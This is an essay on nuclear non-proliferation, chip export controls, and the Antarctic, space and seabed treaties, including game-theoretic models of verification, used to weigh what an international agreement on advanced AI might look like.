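The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. It promotes nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Before the NPT, the agency inspected only the plants and materials that governments had agreed to submit. The treaty extended inspections to all the nuclear material in every member state without the bomb.

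These checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. Each government declares the amount and location of its uranium and plutonium, and plant operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the records. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. If the figures don't match, its board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five nuclear powers can veto a penalty.

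Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants rejected almost exactly this system in 1946, concluding that inspectors could not keep up with nationally owned plants. They were right about some of its weaknesses. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors were checking declared material and had little power to look elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that lets it visit more places and test dust and water for traces of secret work. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it remains voluntary.

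The system has still worked better than the consultants expected, largely because few countries have tried to cheat. Inspectors also get help from satellites and from foreign intelligence agencies, which often find secret plants before the inspectors do.

### What the outsiders objected to

India, which never signed the treaty, objected most strongly to the unequal status of members. Its delegate at the Geneva talks, V. C. Trivedi, argued that a fair treaty would also stop existing arsenals from growing. He said that unequal access to peaceful technology would be even harder to accept than inequality in weapons. India also wanted protection from China. In June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any member that came under nuclear attack, but each of the three could veto action by the Council.

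West Germany hoped to compete with American companies in exporting reactors, and feared that foreign inspectors, perhaps from the Soviet bloc, would steal its industrial secrets. The treaty would exempt the nuclear powers' own plants from inspection. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called it the "Morgenthau Plan squared", after an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

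The negotiators could meet the German objection because it concerned how inspections would work. Under the later inspection agreements, inspectors measure material at agreed points in a plant, so they don't need to see everything. Governments can refuse particular inspectors, and the IAEA must protect commercial secrets. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, kept its own inspectors, and the IAEA checks their work. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, so that their companies would face the same burden as others. The Soviet Union made no such offer until 1982. West Germany signed in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified in 1975.

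Other countries improved the superpowers' 1967 drafts, which mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Article VI, on disarmament, came from a Mexican proposal. Mexico also helped add a duty to share technology to Article IV, which had previously stated only a right. Italy opposed a treaty of unlimited length, so the final text set a term of 25 years, followed by a vote on whether to extend it. The text also allowed for a review conference every five years.

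The treaty's original time limit gave states without nuclear weapons their best way to press the nuclear powers to disarm. They gave it up in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In exchange, they got political promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and efforts towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. More than thirty years later, the test ban is still not in force and the zone doesn't exist. An AI treaty that left some states in control of the technology would give the others more leverage if it had to be renewed.

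### The suppliers' club

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. The treaty had not stopped India, which was not a member, so the main exporters decided to coordinate what they sold. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

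The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list equipment that members should sell only under inspection. Since 1992 the group has also asked buyers without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. It urges particular restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which can produce either fuel for power stations or material for bombs. There are good security reasons for this, but to many developing countries it looked like the commercial monopoly they had feared in the 1960s. The treaty had promised them the fullest possible exchange of technology, and the suppliers then decided in private what that promise meant.

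In 2008, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule on full inspection. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, so it had most of the treaty's benefits without accepting the treaty's central duty.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President John Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are now nine, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened for signature, so of today's nine only India, Pakistan and North Korea have clearly acquired nuclear weapons since then.

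More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and most, including Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina and Libya, stopped before they had any. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. By 1996, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent Russia all the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Any government thinking of giving up a powerful technology in return for a rival's promise will remember that Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

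Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. The treaty's influence is hard to separate from other causes. Countries that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign, and Germany and Japan may have refrained from building one more because of American protection than because of any legal duty. But the superpowers did pressure countries that seemed likely to seek nuclear weapons, and without that pressure South Korea and Taiwan might well have built them.

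They did not apply the same pressure to everyone. The United States tolerated Israel's bomb and eased its pressure on Pakistan when it needed Pakistani help. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

North Korea is the clearest failure of enforcement. It joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1993 IAEA measurements indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but nobody forced it to comply. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Some members dispute that the withdrawal was valid, so counts of the treaty's membership vary by one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* quotes Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA inspections, who blames "lax and inconsistent compliance practices"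 for giving states too much room to evade the rules.

### The promise to disarm

The nuclear powers have partly kept their side of the bargain. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. China was never under such a limit and is expanding its arsenal. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race and argues that competition between the great powers is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation depends on.

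In 2026, diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks in New York reviewing the treaty, but the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important reason was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and its president, Do Hung Viet, called the failure "disastrous for this regime".

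Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that regional disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and thinks that such meetings should focus on other matters. BASIC, a British think tank, thinks the deeper problem is that governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, when each was supposed to be accepted in return for the others. The dispute over Iran fits that description, because one side wanted to discuss a member's duty not to acquire nuclear weapons and the other wanted to discuss the attacks that member had suffered while under inspection. The treaty still binds its members without an agreed conference document, but members without nuclear weapons have less reason to accept stricter inspections if they think the nuclear powers no longer owe them anything.

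### Chip controls without a bargain

The United States has tried to keep China behind in AI through its own export rules, without a treaty. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that writes the rules, said the aim was to restrict technology that China could use to modernise its military. The rules apply far beyond American territory because the leading chips are American designs.

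In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it offered advanced chips and models to countries and companies willing to accept security conditions. This was the closest the United States came to the NPT's exchange of access for restraint, although the United States did not commit to any restraint itself. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

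The United States then loosened the controls on China itself. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is powerful but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the Federal Register notice, the rule that followed in January 2026 requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough of the chips and that the buyer has adequate security. None of the conditions requires China to limit what it does with AI.

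In November 2026 the US government tightened the controls again, on the day Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times, in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), expected the new rule to hurt Chinese companies, which had been using foreign data centres to rent chips they could not legally buy. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. An American company building a data centre in Malaysia can therefore avoid a licence that a Malaysian competitor needs, much as the nuclear powers' companies would have escaped the inspections that West Germany faced.

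| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | A treaty with about 190 members | American regulations |
| **America's main rival** | Also holds the technology and helps enforce the rules | Is the main target |
| **What outsiders promise** | Not to build weapons, and to accept inspection | Nothing |
| **What outsiders get** | Help with civilian technology | Some licences, which Washington can withdraw |
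| **What the holder promises** | To negotiate on disarmament | Nothing |

### The arguments over chip controls

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the United States' one large advantage and that selling it to a military rival would be foolish. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) welcomes the November rule and expects Congress to pass three bills strengthening the controls by the end of the year. One would block sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of ASML's older but still advanced lithography machines to China. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the "door must be slammed shut" on chips reaching China. Its senior Democrat,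 Elizabeth Warren, was just as critical of Nvidia's record.

At that hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling more widely. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, though America should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. Nvidia profits from exports, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, a country that runs its AI on American chips depends on the United States for the next generation, and a country that has been cut off will try to make its own. Britain built a bomb after the McMahon Act, and Europe built Ariane after the dispute over Symphonie. China is now spending heavily on its own chip industry, although it still cannot make the best chips in large numbers.

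Smuggling is a further problem. Huang told the senators that he believes computers containing Nvidia's chips are reaching China illegally. McGuire describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suppliers could ship to it without a licence because it was not Chinese on paper. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips went to China, and Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting them. American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres, whereas nuclear inspectors can count plutonium in countries that have agreed to inspections.

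The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but those developers are still within about six to nine months of the lead. Even a delay of that length could be valuable if AI begins to do most AI research. The controls could also give the United States something to trade, since China might accept limits on its most dangerous projects in return for chips. So far Washington has traded access to chips for money and has not publicly offered it in return for such limits. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to keep China permanently behind, however it behaves.

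Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why such a policy is hard to sustain. Coercion is manageable when it is needed against only a few states and most of the others want to comply. Most countries could do without a bomb if their neighbours had none, but almost every country wants AI for its economy. China, the chief target of the chip controls, has the world's second-largest economy and would have to be a partner in anything like the NPT.

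In the 2017 forum, Julia Macdonald asked whether China would want to collude with the United States over nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union had. The same question applies to AI. China and the United States might share an interest in keeping models that could design a pathogen scarce, since neither would want a small state or a terrorist group to have one. But an AI version of Article I would forbid them to give dangerous models to anyone else, and most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which anyone can download.

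## Agreeing before anyone holds the technology: Antarctica, space and the seabed

When governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states already had the bomb and meant to keep it, so the treaty gave them a privileged status. States that agree before anyone has a technology can all accept the same rules. States did this for Antarctica in 1959, outer space in 1967 and the minerals of the deep seabed in 1982, partly because they feared that one state would take everything.

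### Why it helps not to know who will win

In the earlier example of a race between two states, a deal was worth 1 to each and winning the race was worth 1.5. A leader with an 80% chance of winning valued racing at 1.2, so it refused the deal. If the two states negotiate earlier, when each has a 50% chance, racing is worth only 0.75 to each, and both prefer the deal even if there is no risk of catastrophe. With equal chances, they agree whenever winning is worth less than 2, but a state with an 80% chance agrees only if winning is worth less than 1.25. If winning is worth between 1.25 and 2, the states can agree early but not late, unless the leader gets extra concessions.

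This argument fails if both governments are overconfident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values racing at 1.05 and refuses the treaty. An early treaty also has to hold once one state takes the lead. If that state now has an 80% chance of winning, it would gain 0.2 by leaving, so it stays only if leaving would also bring losses at least that large, for instance in trade or alliances.

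Early on, states also have less to give up, because no company sells the technology and no army has planned around it. In a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre makes the similar point that states may not want to risk an arms race over a weapon whose military value is unclear.

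But Scharre notes that states often don't understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it used in battle. Negotiators also have to define something that doesn't exist yet, and technical limits can soon go out of date. Scharre finds that successful early bans focus on a weapon's purpose. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. A cap on training compute is more like a limit on laser power and can go out of date, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

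### Antarctica: claims on hold

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims, but each reserved the right to. When Soviet scientists built stations in the part claimed by Australia, Australian officials worried that the Soviets would stay permanently and might build missile or submarine bases.

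In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the eleven other countries doing research in Antarctica to negotiate a treaty, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It leaves ownership of the territory unsettled. Under Article IV, states keep their existing claims but cannot enlarge them or make new ones, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. A Soviet station on land claimed by Australia therefore no longer threatened Australia's claim. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions.

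Each of the Antarctic Treaty's twelve original signatories could send observers to any station at any time, without asking permission. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964, although Stalin had refused to let inspectors into the Soviet Union itself. The stations held few military secrets, so opening them to inspection posed little security risk.

The treaty did not mention minerals, and interest in them grew after oil prices rose in the 1970s. By 1988 the members had negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under licence. Australia and France then refused to ratify it after pressure from environmental campaigners and two large oil spills, one of them in Antarctica. In 1991 the members banned mining altogether. From 2048 any state with a vote can call a conference to review the ban.

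In Antarctica, states reopened the rules and made them stricter. This was easier because nobody had found a deposit worth mining through the ice. The freeze on claims has also lasted. Britain and Argentina kept to the treaty in the area it covers even while they fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

### The Moon and bombs in orbit

In February 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon, and an American probe landed four months later. Neither government knew whose astronauts would get there first. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would claim the Moon, build a military base on it, or put nuclear bombs in orbit. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an American claim, because the American lunar programme was larger and gaining quickly.

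President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and the Soviet Union answered with its own proposal within weeks. Both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. Article II forbids states to claim the Moon or any other part of space, by occupation or any other means. Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit and bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. Parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon.

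The superpowers gave up very little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, costs more than a missile in a silo and is harder to control. Both governments had already supported a United Nations resolution against such bombs in 1963. They could therefore accept a ban without inspecting each other's satellites before launch. They left anti-satellite weapons out of the treaty, and later attempts to control those weapons failed.

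The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted nearly sixty years, though it has come under strain. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile designed to carry a warhead around part of an orbit, and the American government decided that the tests did not break the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

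### A rule against monopoly on the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the few countries with the right technology might divide the seabed among themselves. The seabed beyond national jurisdiction covers about 54% of the oceans, according to the International Seabed Authority, which now governs mining there.

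The Law of the Sea Convention, negotiated from 1973 to 1982, made these minerals the "common heritage of mankind". No state can own them while they lie on the seabed, and the Authority licenses mining and shares the proceeds. Under the original text, United Nations (1982), a company applying for a site has to find an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal value. The Authority then chooses which part to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company that made one part much better than the other would risk losing the better one.

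Sharing the proceeds would not stop one country from taking all the best sites. Article 6 of Annex III therefore tells the Authority to refuse an application for a nodule site outside the reserved areas in either of two cases:

- The sponsoring state's existing sites, together with the new one, would cover more than 30% of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres around the new site. This limits a state to 120,000 square kilometres within about 360 kilometres of the centre.
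- The state already holds 2% of all the seabed that the Authority has neither reserved nor closed to mining.

If several states sponsor a consortium, each state counts only its own share. The Authority can make an exception if it finds that the new site would not let a state monopolise mining or exclude others from it.

France and the Soviet Union both wanted a stronger rule. They hoped to mine the seabed and feared that consortia led by American companies would get there first. According to the record of the United Nations' *170th Plenary meeting* (1982), the Soviet delegate calculated that the 2% limit would still let one state hold some 2 million square kilometres, an area about the size of Mexico and large enough for more than 25 nodule sites of the usual size. The Soviet Union wanted to halve the limit to 1%, and argued that a monopoly would make the "common heritage" meaningless. It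 also called "first come, first served" a relic of colonialism.

The French delegate said that a few countries could corner the available sites before developing countries had the technology to mine them. France proposed that an applicant with no site should have priority over one that already had two or more. It also warned that investors might use different partners to gain control of the best areas "under different names". The final text kept the 2% limit, which restricted no state at the time because none held a site under the convention.

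### What the industrial states removed

In October 1977, after a frustrating round of talks, the United States began threatening to mine the seabed on its own to gain leverage. According to Multinational Monitor (1978), the chief US negotiator, Elliot Richardson, told a congressional committee that other countries had to know that mining would "go forward with or without a treaty". In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing American companies to mine in international waters. Developing countries then made a large concession, guaranteeing Western companies that were already exploring the seabed the right to mine their sites, according to Multinational Monitor (1982).

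It was not enough for President Ronald Reagan's administration, and the United States voted against the convention on 30 April 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. According to *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), a critical report by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, 130 countries voted in favour and 17 abstained. Britain and West Germany were among those that abstained, and they later refused to sign. The International Seabed Authority (2022) attributes the refusals mainly to a failure to resolve basic ideological disputes over the mining rules.

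One of the most disputed terms was a duty to share technology. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, companies with contracts had to provide it on fair commercial terms. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

Metal prices fell in the 1980s and nobody mined the seabed. By the early 1990s, the convention's supporters needed the industrial states' money and participation, and in July 1994 governments agreed to change the rules before the convention took effect that November. The changes, printed with the convention in the United Nations' *Law of the Sea* (2022), removed the duty to transfer technology, the production permits, and a clause about preventing monopoly when several companies competed for those permits. The 1994 agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's governing council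 if it joined, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

The numerical limits on monopoly stayed, probably because they protect industrial states from one another, whereas the duty to transfer technology would have burdened all of them.

Those limits apply to the states that sponsor companies, and one company can have several sponsors. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has exploration contracts through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. This resembles the problem France described in 1982. The International Seabed Authority's *Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration for Polymetallic Nodules in the Area* (2013) came with a plan to consider aligning the monopoly rules for different minerals. Members were still negotiating anti-monopoly rules for commercial mining in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July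 2026* (2026). An AI treaty that limited each state's share of compute would have the same gap if one company could spread its data centres across several states.

### The United States goes its own way

Interest in the seabed has revived because its metals are used in batteries and weapons, and China dominates the processing of many of them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to issue its own mining licenses, including for international waters, Terra Daily reported. The legal basis is the 1980 law, which Congress passed expecting the United States to join the convention eventually, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*.

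The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the applications. Its page *Deep Seabed Mining* describes a January 2026 rule that combines public consultation on exploration licences and commercial permits. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company filed the first combined application, for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application*.

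Others followed quickly. In the main nodule zone, between Mexico and Hawaii, companies have now received or requested American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). Most of the applications came within a year and a half, while the Authority has been issuing licences for 25 years. Some applications overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out. They also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They therefore threaten the arrangement meant to guarantee poorer countries a share.

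The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, says that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. The United States never joined the convention and follows its own statute. China has sided with the Authority. *Can Multilateralism Survive Deep Seabed Mining Race?*, from the Institute for China-America Studies, argues that this improves China's image as a power that follows the rules.

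The Authority has some leverage over The Metals Company because it could cancel the subsidiaries' contracts. But in July 2026 its council extended the Nauru-sponsored contract. Several members insisted that the extension would not affect an inquiry into whether contractors had broken the rules. Forty-six countries want a pause or moratorium on mining because scientists know too little about the damage it would do.

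In September, NOAA's decision to advance The Metals Company's exploration application led to a lawsuit. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses the agency of withholding documents the public had a right to see. The company expects a decision on its licence and its commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

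### The Moon treaty that few states joined

The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming the Moon, but it does not specify who owns resources mined there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle this by making the Moon's resources a common heritage too. Its parties promised to set up rules for mining once it was "about to become feasible". This postponed the hardest bargaining until some states would know they were ahead.

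American space enthusiasts campaigned against the agreement, and the United States never signed it. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left the agreement with 17 parties, none of which can launch its own astronauts. Since 2015 American law has let companies own what they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Dozens of countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which state that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory.

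The fear of 1966 has also returned. In 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon and warned that the first country to build one there could declare a "keep-out zone" around it.

In these cases, rules about resources lasted while mining was a distant prospect, but governments reopened them once it seemed near. Bans on weapons lasted better, even when the technology was within reach, because the weapons offered their owners little. The difference is clearest on the seabed. A 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the ocean floor has caused hardly any dispute, since submarines can hide missiles better, while states have argued over the mineral nodules there for almost sixty years. AGI would be valuable to both armies and companies, so an early agreement on it would probably come under more pressure than any of these treaties.

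### Whether it is still early for AI

AI in general is well past the early stage. Companies and armies already depend on it, and investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of more capable systems. But nobody has built superintelligence, so no business would have to withdraw a product if governments banned it. The pursuit of superintelligence is where the Moon race was in 1966, when large programmes were under way but nobody had reached the goal.

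Governments are no longer equally uncertain about who will build superintelligence first. The United States leads by six to nine months and has far more compute, so it has reason to think its chance is better than even. But neither an American president nor the executives of AI companies can be sure whether the government, a company or a few executives would control the first superintelligence. That uncertainty could make people in the leading country want limits too.

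There may be little time left to reach an agreement before someone builds AGI. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. He means a system that can do the mental work an ordinary person can, which is a lower bar than doing essentially all mental work. The same month, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are judgements, and Legg works for a company trying to build AGI.

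Past treaties give an idea of how long an agreement might take:

| | Articles in main text | First proposal | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer Space Treaty** | 17 | May 1966 | October 1967 | 17 months |
| **Antarctic Treaty** | 14 | May 1958 | June 1961 | About 3 years |
| **Law of the Sea Convention** | 320 | November 1967 | November 1994 | 27 years |

A treaty proposed today that moved as fast as the Outer Space Treaty would be ready to sign around the end of August 2027 and would take effect in May 2028. But that speed depended on earlier work by the United Nations, which had agreed on many of the treaty's principles in 1963.

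Forecasts of a technology's arrival can also be badly wrong. Negotiators in the 1970s wrote detailed limits on seabed production because they expected mining to begin within years, and it still hasn't. If AGI is similarly late, governments have time for a detailed treaty but may spend it regulating the wrong things. If AGI arrives as soon as Legg and the AI Futures Project forecast, the only treaty that could be ready in time is a short one between a few governments.

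## How to check compliance without exposing secrets

Even a short treaty between a few governments would need a way to catch cheating. The parties could inspect each other, but inspections good enough to do this may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state, as Soviet leaders had reason to fear in 1946. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states have so seldom agreed to limit their weapons.

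### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because states worry about what else inspectors might see. Fear of cheating cannot explain the rarity by itself, because a state can prove compliance by opening its territory, and inspectors cost little compared with an arms race. But if each extra inspection makes a state much easier to attack, there may be no level of inspection that both satisfies its rival and leaves it safe.

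Some treaties avoid the problem because spies, satellites and newspapers reveal enough. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. They can make a deal without inspections if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **δ** | Value of a benefit one period from now, compared with the same benefit today | 0.9 |
| **λ** | Chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon | 0.1 |
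| **τ** | Chance that the other state detects a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| **k** | Cost of one period of secret work | 0.05 |
| **S** | How much better off the two states are together with the deal than without it | 2 |
| **W** | Value of the future to the cheat once it has the weapon | W − V = 8 |
| **V** | Value of the future to the cheat if the other state catches it without the weapon and the deal ends | |

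The right-hand side is what a state expects to gain from one period of cheating, after paying for it. The left-hand side is what it expects to lose. *S* is the most that the other state could offer as a reward for compliance without ending up worse off. A cheating state loses that reward if the other state detects the work, and also if the work succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapon.

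With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.67 and the left-hand side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 0.30. The watching state must therefore detect about 30% of attempts in each period. If secret work is twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2), it must detect about 72%. If the weapon brings a smaller advantage (W − V = 5), 14% is enough.

This is why Coe and Vaynman think that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban: a few hidden bombs matter less to a state whose rival already has a hundred. A ban on superintelligence would be like the complete ban, because one violation could be decisive. Fast progress in AI would also raise λ.

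When a state's own intelligence isn't enough to check compliance, the other side has to help by admitting inspectors, flying its aircraft less secretly or handing over records. What the watching state learns must also not help it so much that it would rather attack or win an arms race than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections had no such side effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

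### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. One followed the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that had hidden the programmes and also guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

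Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account, since he and his officials discuss whether particular inspections would endanger the regime. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so fear for the regime was probably not its only reason for resisting inspections.

The great powers limited their battleships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Such inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused them at home because they would reveal how weak its forces were, which its naval minister called the "bareness of the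 cupboard". France relied on Britain's promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing that promise if it had learned of this weakness.

In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count from space. The main exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and rode on trucks, so satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The final treaty let inspectors watch the gate of a missile plant without looking at everything inside.

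Inspectors also used a measuring device to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which was allowed but looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the device measured the neutrons coming from the missiles' warheads. The measurements showed which missile was present and revealed little else.

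The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure the share of arming that the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and in each one governments also had other reasons to distrust a deal.

### Sorting technologies

Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2023 study by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to judge which weapons are easiest to control. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easily an outsider can tell each one's military use from its civilian use and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and they are more likely to come across other secrets when the technology is widespread.

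| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970, early satellites. *Best prospects for a deal* | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery. *Deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections* |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons. *Deals that need intrusive inspections or a narrow ban* | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, modern satellites. *Almost no deals* |

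Some technologies changed categories over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, after the Americans asked to inspect both. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, and the superpowers agreed to limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites rather than these changes. Both developments probably mattered, since sharper photographs would not help if missiles and space rockets looked the same.

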